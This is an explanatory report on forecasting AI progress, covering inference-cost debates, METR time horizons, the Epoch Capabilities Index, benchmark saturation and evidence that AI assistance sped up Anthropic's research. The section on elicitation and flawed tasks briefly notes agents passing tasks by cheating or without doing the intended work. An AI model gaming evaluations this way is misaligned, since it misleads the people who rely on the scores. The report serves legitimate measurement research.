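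Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, that unsustainable spending explained part of METR's trend, and that practical use would increasingly lag behind that trend. He acknowledged that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated prices for OpenAI's reasoning models from o1's prices, which may have made them look several times too expensive.

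Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues instead that longer tasks take more tokens, just as they take a person more hours, so the total cost can grow without making AI less competitive with human labor. On this view, spending becomes unsustainable only if it keeps rising as a share of what a person would cost.

Redwood then tested this with METR's data on individual runs. On tasks close in length to each model's time horizon, successful runs typically cost about 3% of what it would cost to pay a person, and that share had not risen as horizons grew. Redwood also recalculated the horizons, counting a task as completed only if the agent stayed under a spending limit. With limits between 1/4 and 1/32 of the human cost, horizons since 2024 still doubled about every three months.

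It also identified a problem with Ord's method, which based costs on the spending limit per task. That limit has to cover the most expensive tasks that contribute to a model's horizon, and most tasks cost much less. GPT-5 needed a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but its successful runs on tasks of that length had a median cost of $1.29.

The 3% figure is too favorable to AI because it leaves out failures. About half of attempts fail at the time horizon, so if failures cost as much as successes, the true figure is nearer 6%. Some early reasoning models spent far more on failures than on successes. Successful runs also probably cost less than average for their length. But Redwood's argument is still stronger on METR's tasks, because these corrections would have to multiply the figure by more than 30 to reach human cost, and the test with spending limits doesn't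 depend on the 3% figure.

AISI's figures give Ord some support, though. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. If token use rose only in proportion to human time, an agent that used 5,000 tokens on a one-minute task would use 12 million on a 40-hour week's work, not billions. These are rough orders of magnitude, but they suggest that agents may use more tokens per hour of human work on very long tasks than on short ones.

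### Moving along the curve or shifting it

Each model has a curve of performance against inference spending. A larger budget moves the user along that curve, while a better model shifts the whole curve. Only better models can keep improving performance indefinitely without raising the cost of the same work.

AISI's cybersecurity results allow a rough comparison between larger token budgets and better models. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The horizon grew 7-fold with 20 times as many tokens, so the tokens allowed per hour of human work nearly tripled. With the budget fixed at 2.5 million, horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth a year. A year of better models therefore lengthened horizons nearly as much as a 20-fold larger budget did.

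The two effects are hard to separate completely because newer models' curves are also steeper. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came from a shift in the curve, but that some achievements, such as gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably relied on spending much more relative to what a human would cost.

### Falling prices and rising bills

Epoch AI replied to Ord that he had looked only at models that were state of the art when they came out, which leaves out how quickly the cost of reaching each level of performance then falls. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost nearly three times as much, but the total cost fell by about a factor of three in eight months, equivalent to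 fivefold a year.

Epoch AI's rough overall estimate is that the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Cheaper chips, smaller models trained on larger ones' answers, and reasoning that takes fewer tokens all contribute. An earlier Epoch AI estimate ranged from 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the performance level. The newer estimate is safer for forecasting because the earlier analysis didn't account for reasoning models and was more exposed to developers tuning models for the benchmarks. Even 5 to 10 times may be too high, because small models trained on larger ones' answers also tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use. Still, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology.

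The most ambitious tasks keep getting more expensive. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. Buyers who always want the best available performance may pay more each year, even though the price of matching the previous year's performance falls sharply.

High initial costs delay practical use. If an agent first manages a task at ten times the human price, and its cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, it matches the human price after 12 to 17 months. Ord's growing lag would appear only if each new capability initially cost more, relative to human labor, than the one before.

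### Capacity for running agents

The number of agents that companies can run depends on chips' memory as well as their raw computing power. SemiAnalysis explains that long agent sessions strain memory because the model has to keep intermediate results for all the earlier text. Epoch AI therefore built an index of how fast different chips run such workloads and combined it with chip sales. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as much agent work.

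Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. They base this estimate of supply mainly on projected shipments of memory chips, and data center delays could hold that supply back.

Demand may grow faster than capacity. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* covers usage by the company's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay. Doubling every month means growing about 4,000-fold in a year, which can't last long if capacity grows only 4.6-fold. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned that a shortage was probably near if trends continued. It expected the price of frontier access to rise and everyday users to move to smaller models. Frontier prices could rise this way even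 as the cost of any fixed level of performance kept falling.

### Metrics that account for spending

In July 2026, METR researcher Tom Cunningham published a survey of alternatives to a single score, all based on curves of score against money spent (METR, 2026).

| Metric | What it measures | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget | How well each model does for the same money | Scores are still rising at the limit |
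| Score at the plateau | The best result at any reasonable cost | The curve never flattens |
| Cost of a fixed score | The cheapest way to reach a chosen result | A model can't reach it at any price |
| Returns to spending | The gain from each doubling or tenfold increase | The curve has no regular shape |
| Expenditure horizon | The budget at which people overtake the agent | The agent wins at every budget |
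| Human-relative cost | Human cost divided by agent cost for the same result | The ratio depends on the result chosen |

Fixed budgets remain useful for comparing very strong models. AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens in one analysis because models succeeded too often without the limit for AISI to calculate time horizons. Comparing models at a fixed score is better for tracking prices, but it misses the new abilities that matter most at the frontier.

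For tasks with a clear right answer, the survey also describes the cost-of-pass, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success. An agent that charges $2 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time has a cost-of-pass of $8. This assumes that retries are independent and that recognizing success is free. If an engineer paid $120 an hour has to spend ten minutes checking each attempt, checking adds $80 and the expected cost rises to $88. If the engineer could do the task in an hour, using the agent saves only $32, and a lower price per token could save at most another $8.

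## How can models of different generations be compared?

A shared budget makes a comparison between two models fairer, but the comparison also needs a test that suits both. Such a test rarely exists for models released a few years apart. Old tests are saturated by the time newer models arrive, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that hard tests can't distinguish a bad model from an extremely bad one, because both score 0%. A benchmark separates models only while their scores are between these extremes, and frontier models move through that range quickly.

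| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Score near the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | GPT-3, 2020: 44% | Chinchilla, March 2022: 68% | GPT-4, March 2023: 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Claude 2, July 2023: 35% | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024: 47% | Grok 4, July 2025: 87% |
| FrontierMath (very difficult math) | Best model, November 2024: under 2% | o4-mini, April 2025: about 27% | Best model, September 2026: 94% |

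Epoch AI compiled the GPQA Diamond scores, and the writer Benjamin Todd reported the latest FrontierMath score. MMLU and GPQA Diamond offer four options per question, so guessing earns about 25%, and Claude 2 scored only ten points above that on GPQA Diamond. MMLU had little room left after GPT-4, and GPT-4o scored only about two points higher fourteen months later. FrontierMath is too hard to measure how much better GPT-4 was than GPT-3, because both would score close to zero.

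### Contamination, flawed tasks and elicitation

Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to ability. One is contamination, when test questions or their answers get into a model's training text. It tends to favor newer models, because their training text is more likely to have been collected after the benchmark was published and to include discussions of it.

Keeping tasks private reduces the risk. Of the 228 tasks METR uses to measure time horizons, 34 are public. When METR (2026) left those out, most models' 50% time horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7 hours.

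Contamination probably doesn't explain the drop, though it would look similar. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the tasks behind the drop. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100% of attempts on four of them, compared with 0 to 50% for its predecessor, and it is also good at similar optimization work elsewhere. METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

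Flawed questions lower the highest score a model can legitimately get on a benchmark. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, and a model that scores 99% has probably seen the key. Agent tasks can have other flaws. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 and rewrote 40, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring program had errors, or a model could easily pass without doing the intended work.

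Comparisons also depend on elicitation, since a model given poor tools or too few tokens will do worse than it could. METR tries out harnesses on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model on the full set. Afterward, it checks whether the model had enough tokens, and reviewers look for attempts that passed by cheating.

METR switched its testing software in the same revision and measured the effect on the old tasks. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. These changes are well within the margins of error. But GPT-4o and o3 did score significantly better with the old software, so testing software can suit some models more than others.

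Retesting old models would help, but it is often impossible because developers have withdrawn them. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also can't use a modern harness without major changes to the harness. For reasons like these, METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the revised tasks, and its long-run trend combines new and old measurements.

### How ECI links different tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around the lack of a shared test by using models that took more than one. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

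score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how sharply the benchmark separates models with capabilities near *D*. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores.

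Suppose there are two tests. The old one has a difficulty of 0, and both have a slope of 1.

| | Old test | New test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| Model B | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| Model C | not taken | 73% | 5 |

Model B scored 88% on the old test, which puts it 2 units above that test's difficulty, since 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2)) is 0.88. It scored 12% on the new test, which puts it 2 units below, so the new test has a difficulty of 4. Model C scored 73% on the new test, which puts it 1 unit above, at 5. C is therefore 5 units ahead of A, although they never took the same test. The formula also predicts that A would score about 2% on the new test and C about 99% on the old one.

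C's estimated lead over B depends on the new test's slope. If the slope were 2 instead of 1, B would be only 1 unit below the test's difficulty and C half a unit above it. That would put the difficulty at 3 and C's capability at 3.5, so C's lead would shrink from 3 units to 1.5. Results from a second model that took both tests can show which slope is right. A model that scored 95% on the old test, which puts its capability at 3, should score 27% on the new test if the slope is 1 but 50% if it is 2.

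Epoch AI's data cover about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, but most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks, so some links between generations rest on few scores. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes a newer version of the calculation that produces a range of plausible values for each model and a better-justified measure of this uncertainty.

ECI's zero point and the size of its units are arbitrary. GPT-5's score went from 2.7 on the original scale to 150 on the current one only because Epoch AI changed the units. GPT-4's score of 126 therefore doesn't mean it has 84% of GPT-5's capability. One point also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of percentage points on any test, because the number depends on the test's slope and on how close the model's ECI score is to the test's difficulty.

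### How METR measures a time horizon

METR puts all its tasks on one scale, the time a human expert needs to complete them. The current set, Time Horizon 1.1, contains 66 short software actions, some taking only seconds; 157 longer tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity; and the five RE-Bench tasks.

METR first times paid professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, as they do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, METR counts it as a four-hour task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

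An agent then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and METR fits a curve to its success rates:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* and β are the numbers METR estimates for each model. When *t* equals *h* the formula gives 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast success declines as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). Values of 12 hours for *h* and 0.6 for β roughly match METR's results for Opus 4.6:

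| Human time | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 1.2 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is the time a person would need, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

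METR also times people who are new to the task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

### Why the scale runs out at 16 hours

METR needs both shorter and longer tasks to locate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the others. No task is longer than 30 hours, so the last row of the table above is an extrapolation.

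The new tasks reduced the uncertainty in the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. The upper end of its confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The revision also raised GPT-5's estimated horizon from 138 to 214 minutes.

Opus 4.6 nearly exhausted the set soon afterward. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model's horizon. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least once. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Models may well have horizons longer than 16 hours, but Time Horizon 1.1 can't reliably distinguish 20 hours from 60.

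METR had also found a mistake in its calculation. The fitting program penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Correcting the mistake on March 3, 2026, lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

### How much depends on modeling choices

The mistake prompted METR to test other choices in its analysis, and it found that success on very short tasks has a surprising influence on the estimate. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The formula gives failure on a trivial task a probability near zero, so even a few such failures flatten the curve. Without them, the curve can be steeper and fall to 50% at a shorter task length.

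| Choice | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Drawing a different set of tasks | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Using a different curve | Down by up to 35% |
| Leaving out public tasks | Usually small; down 40% for Opus 4.6 |
| Capping human times at 8 hours | Down 10 to 15% |
| Correcting for errors in human times | Perhaps down 30%, with 0 to 60% possible |

METR is least sure about the last row. It calculates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are the most likely to be too high, which inflates the time horizons of the best models.

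Most of these corrections lower the horizon, but a reasonable correction can also raise it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, points out that METR ignores people who tried a task and failed, and that counting their attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all task lengths equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope.

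If METR assigned its best people to the hardest tasks, those tasks would look too short relative to the easy ones, and the doubling time would be wrong too. ErnestScribbler could not test for this possible bias. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the human data more broadly, calling the group of people METR timed extremely small and biased.

METR (2026) warned in January that many people overstate the precision of its measurements. The measurements are precise enough to show that Opus 4.6 is far ahead of GPT-4, but not to establish whether a model's time horizon is 8 hours or 16.

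### METR's November 2026 update

METR responded to the shortage of difficult tasks with a new task set, TH2, and a capability index, MCI. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes the added tasks as more open-ended and far longer than the original ones. Kinniment and colleagues present MCI alongside time horizons rather than as a replacement. An index has the advantage of not having to express every result as human working time, but it lacks the unit that made time horizons easy to understand.

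Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. Three attempts at a 100-hour task would cost $36,000 at the $120 an hour that METR has used as the cost of an engineer, even if everyone succeeded. Estimating the times is cheaper but brings back the errors that METR found in Time Horizon 1.1.

Open-ended work is also difficult to score, because no program can check it. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers graded the results. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". These grades show that models improved, but nobody can calculate a growth rate from them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

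### Do equal steps mean equal progress?

Gregory Lewis, a contractor for the research group Forethought, argued in August 2026 that the numerical scales have the same problem, though it is less obvious. A difference of ten degrees Celsius is the same anywhere on the temperature scale, but Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. The measures can rank models, but the distances between models depend on how researchers built the scale.

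Claims about acceleration depend on the scale used to score models, because they compare the sizes of steps. If the best model scores 10, 20, 30 and 40 in four successive years, progress looks steady. Squaring the scores gives 100, 400, 900 and 1,600, and progress seems to accelerate. Taking natural logarithms gives 2.3, 3.0, 3.4 and 3.7, and progress seems to slow down. All three scales put the models in the same order, so we can't tell from the ranking alone which scale is right.

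The distances between models on ECI depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. If the curves can have any rising shape, the scores show only the order of the models. People also design benchmarks to separate the models of their own time. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. Many of the new ones test math, coding and long chains of reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. Lewis suggests that this change in the benchmarks could explain some or all of ECI's apparent speedup in 2024, though the evidence is far from conclusive.

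Time horizons are measured in human time, but an extra hour doesn't necessarily represent a fixed gain in capability. If capability were proportional to minutes, the rise from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. Lewis thinks it more plausible that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, so that each doubling of the horizon is a similar step in capability. In METR's data, each doubling corresponds to about six more percentage points of tasks solved.

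Doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a fixed relationship between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a one-hour horizon, in early 2025. Part of the rapid growth in that period may therefore reflect the tasks rather than the models. The growth since then is more impressive, because the same proportional increase is harder to achieve beyond that range.

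The best reply to Lewis is that many forecasts don't need equal intervals. We can check a prediction that some model will reach an ECI of 170 by a given date even if a point represents more capability in one part of the scale than another, as long as Epoch AI keeps the scale consistent. The same is true of a prediction of how many months open models will take to match today's best closed one.

Some differences in speed also remain under any change of scale. If one company's models take 11 months to get from one score to another and a second company's take 18, stretching the scale between those scores changes neither duration. In ECI, nostalgebraist found the 2024 speedup at OpenAI but not at Anthropic. If a stretched section of the scale had caused it, both companies should have shown a speedup when their models reached that section.

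That comparison doesn't rule out Lewis's explanation. If newer benchmarks favor reasoning models, the first company to train them heavily would also be the first whose progress seemed to speed up. The change in OpenAI's models would be real, but its size would depend on which benchmarks Epoch AI included. Epoch AI says the main limit on its analysis is the shortage of benchmarks that cover a wide enough range of models, and it would like more benchmarks outside programming and math.

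The choice of scale matters even more for long-range forecasts. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four plausible growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 results. The curves match the existing data equally well but give very different forecasts.

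## Has capability growth accelerated?

By most measures, AI capabilities have improved faster since 2024 than before. Researchers disagree about whether a second speedup began in late 2025 and whether AI itself caused it.

### Shorter doubling times

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It rose from about two seconds for GPT-2, released in February 2019, to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which is ten and a half doublings in six years. METR found that an exponential curve fit these models much better than a linear or hyperbolic one, so a constant doubling time summarized the data well. Models released from 2024 on already seemed to be improving faster, but there were only about six of them.

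METR re-estimated 14 models on the larger task set for its January 2026 revision. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

Part of that change came from the new tasks. The old set had given doubling times of 165 and 109 days for the same periods. The new set lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But on both sets, the doubling time gets shorter when the fit excludes earlier models, so the new tasks can't be the whole explanation.

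In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months for public models on TH2, the task set with longer and more open-ended work. Press reports sometimes confuse METR's figures. Newsroom America, for example, describes METR's original plot as showing a doubling every four months.

| Estimate | Models | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year | A 12-hour horizon one year later |
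|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | Original set | 7 months | 3.3× | 39 hours |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 4.3 months | 6.9× | 83 hours |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 2.9 months | 17× | 209 hours |
| November 2026 | Public models | TH2 | 3.6 months | 10× | 121 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. From there, projections at the March 2025 and November 2026 rates differ by a factor of three after one year and more than nine after two.

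The November figure lies between the two from January, so it gives no sign that the trend steepened again during 2026. Differences in the tasks and models could easily hide a small change.

Models released in early 2026 beat the old trend. Cotra calculated that the long-run rate implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours in November 2025, it would have reached about 6 hours in February and 8 in April. METR's estimates for the best models in those months were 12 and 17 hours. No single model can settle whether growth has accelerated, because the 6-hour prediction for February falls inside the 95% interval for Opus 4.6, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

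The fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 makes little difference to the doubling time. The largest cut to any model's time horizon was 20%, or about a third of a doubling, and horizons doubled about six and a half times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Among reasoning models, the best score rose from 136.6 for o1-mini to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in 21 months. At 6 points a year, that gain would have taken more than four years.

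Claude Fable 5 still had the highest score in early September 2026, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Claude Opus 5 (161.6) and GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1), both from July, scored too close to it to be ranked lower with confidence. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 166.

The two-segment fit described at the beginning split the models by date rather than by type, and its data ended in December 2025. It gave 8.3 points a year before the split and 15.5 after. By either method, the pace roughly doubled.

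### Eight curves on four metrics

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves to test whether progress had sped up suddenly or gradually. It used four metrics: ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of math benchmarks, and the coding benchmark WeirdML V2.

For ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and checked its predictions for later ones. It then repeated this, adding one model to the fit each time, until the data ran out. It scored the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after the fitted data. Epoch AI also prepared the data in several ways, because a company that releases models more often can seem to be progressing faster. One version filled the gaps between record-setting models with straight lines to remove this effect.

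Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on three of the four metrics. On those three, reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth metric, WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

The smooth curves that came close on those three metrics lead to very different forecasts from the separate lines. With separate lines, progress continues at the new pace, while a hyperbola keeps getting steeper and reaches infinity at a finite date. The separate lines also rely on hindsight, since nobody could have drawn one for reasoning models before September 2024.

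All three metrics that show acceleration consist mostly of programming and math problems. Epoch AI warns that capabilities may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check automatically.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of a second speedup comes from one company, Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. Scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of ECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that the pace of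 progress on well-specified tasks roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its speedup, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. The table shows how fast each company's best ECI score rose between pairs of models.

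| Developer | From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 2.2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 14.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 16.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 15.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 8.6 |
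| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 22.4 |

From Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's best score rose by an average of 12.9 points a year. Its recent pace of 22.4 points a year is about 1.7 times as fast. But the seven months before the speedup were unusually slow, and the recent pace is only about 1.4 times as fast as in the year before Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release. METR lists a slow historical baseline among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

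The speedup might also have been a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reported that outside estimates put the model on the existing post-2024 trend in public ECI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), accepts that a jump could explain the scores of Anthropic's public models. The unreleased models in METR's chart rule out a jump alone, and they raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. But a smaller jump with a moderate speedup is still possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the chart without the mid-sized Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well.

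Outsiders can't repeat most of METR's analysis because its estimates of algorithmic progress, its analysis of bottlenecks and its forecasts for a future model are among the redacted material. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers. Even with full access, outsiders might not be able to tell whether capability growth has accelerated, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

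### Did AI cause the speedup?

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

If METR is right, AI must be making researchers several times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Capabilities depend on both training compute and the compute multipliers that researchers discover. Let *c* and *s* be the yearly growth rates of the two on a logarithmic scale, so that total growth is *c* + *s*. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling total growth requires the growth of multipliers to rise from *s* to *c* + 2*s*, or by a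 factor of

2 + c/s

This is 2.5 if compute contributes half as much growth as multipliers do, and 3 if it contributes the same amount. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need compute for experiments, which AI assistance doesn't supply. If labor and experiments matter equally, making discovery 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labor, the square of the speedup. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the faster pace takes still more labor. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast.

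Anthropic employees informally report a figure of about 12, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. If a tenfold boost seems implausible under those conditions, that is a reason to doubt METR's 80%.

nostalgebraist's simpler explanation is that OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025 each sped up about twofold by adopting large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either speedup, so it was also faster once both had happened, which let it catch up and take the lead. If AI assistance had caused a second speedup on top of the reinforcement learning one, we might expect the frontier to be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but it isn't.

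OpenAI's record supports this reading. Its researchers had coding agents too, yet its models' ECI scores rose only slightly faster after GPT-5 than before. On AECI, OpenAI's models gained about 24 points a year from GPT-4o to o3 and only about 17 a year from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic may have used AI better, but its tools or methods would then have to be far ahead of OpenAI's.

Anthropic's pretraining loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, which is evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it can't have directly caused that faster fall. The timing is also a little awkward. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a reasoning mode in February 2025, so Anthropic would have to have waited several months before scaling up its reinforcement learning. METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still credited AI with most of the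 current acceleration, though outsiders don't know how strong that data was.

The two explanations are partly compatible, since reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration and AI assistance could have sustained it as the initial gains ran out. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that AI labor contributed to the speedup but thinks some of it occurred because progress became easier, for example through reinforcement learning.

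Anthropic could largely settle the dispute by publishing how much reinforcement learning compute it used for each model. nostalgebraist's account requires a large increase in that compute shortly before the speedup. METR's finding about total training compute doesn't rule out such an increase, because Anthropic could have moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning while the total kept growing at its old rate.

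Measuring efficiency gains separately for each stage of training would also help distinguish between the explanations. If AI assistance is the main cause, efficiency gains should have sped up in pretraining as well as in reinforcement learning, and the pretraining speedup should be large enough to account for much of the rise in capabilities. If late adoption of reinforcement learning is the main cause, most of the improvement should come from that stage.

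Outsiders can also look for evidence of the cause in later models. If it was a one-time change in training methods, Anthropic's progress should follow a steady new trend, or slow once the method stops scaling. If AI assistance is driving progress, the trend should steepen as the assistants improve, unless diminishing returns or a shortage of compute for experiments cancels out the gain. Other companies with similar assistants should also speed up in that case.

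### One break, two or a continuous curve?

The evidence best supports a single break in the industry-wide trend, in 2024. The break appears in ECI, time horizons and math scores, and it coincides with a known change in how developers trained and ran their models.

A second break is much less certain. The best ECI score from any developer rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. If the two periods are instead divided at GPT-5 Pro, released two months later, the rates are 12.8 and 18.2, because GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points higher than GPT-5. Since the acceleration depends on this two-month shift, it is weak evidence of either a break or a continuously accelerating curve. Such a curve could still bend too gently to show up in less than two years of data.

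The capabilities of Anthropic's models probably began improving faster in late 2025, because the change appears in both the company's internal scores and the public ones. They improved between 1.4 and 2 times as fast as before, and the public evidence doesn't show how much of the speedup came from AI assistance.

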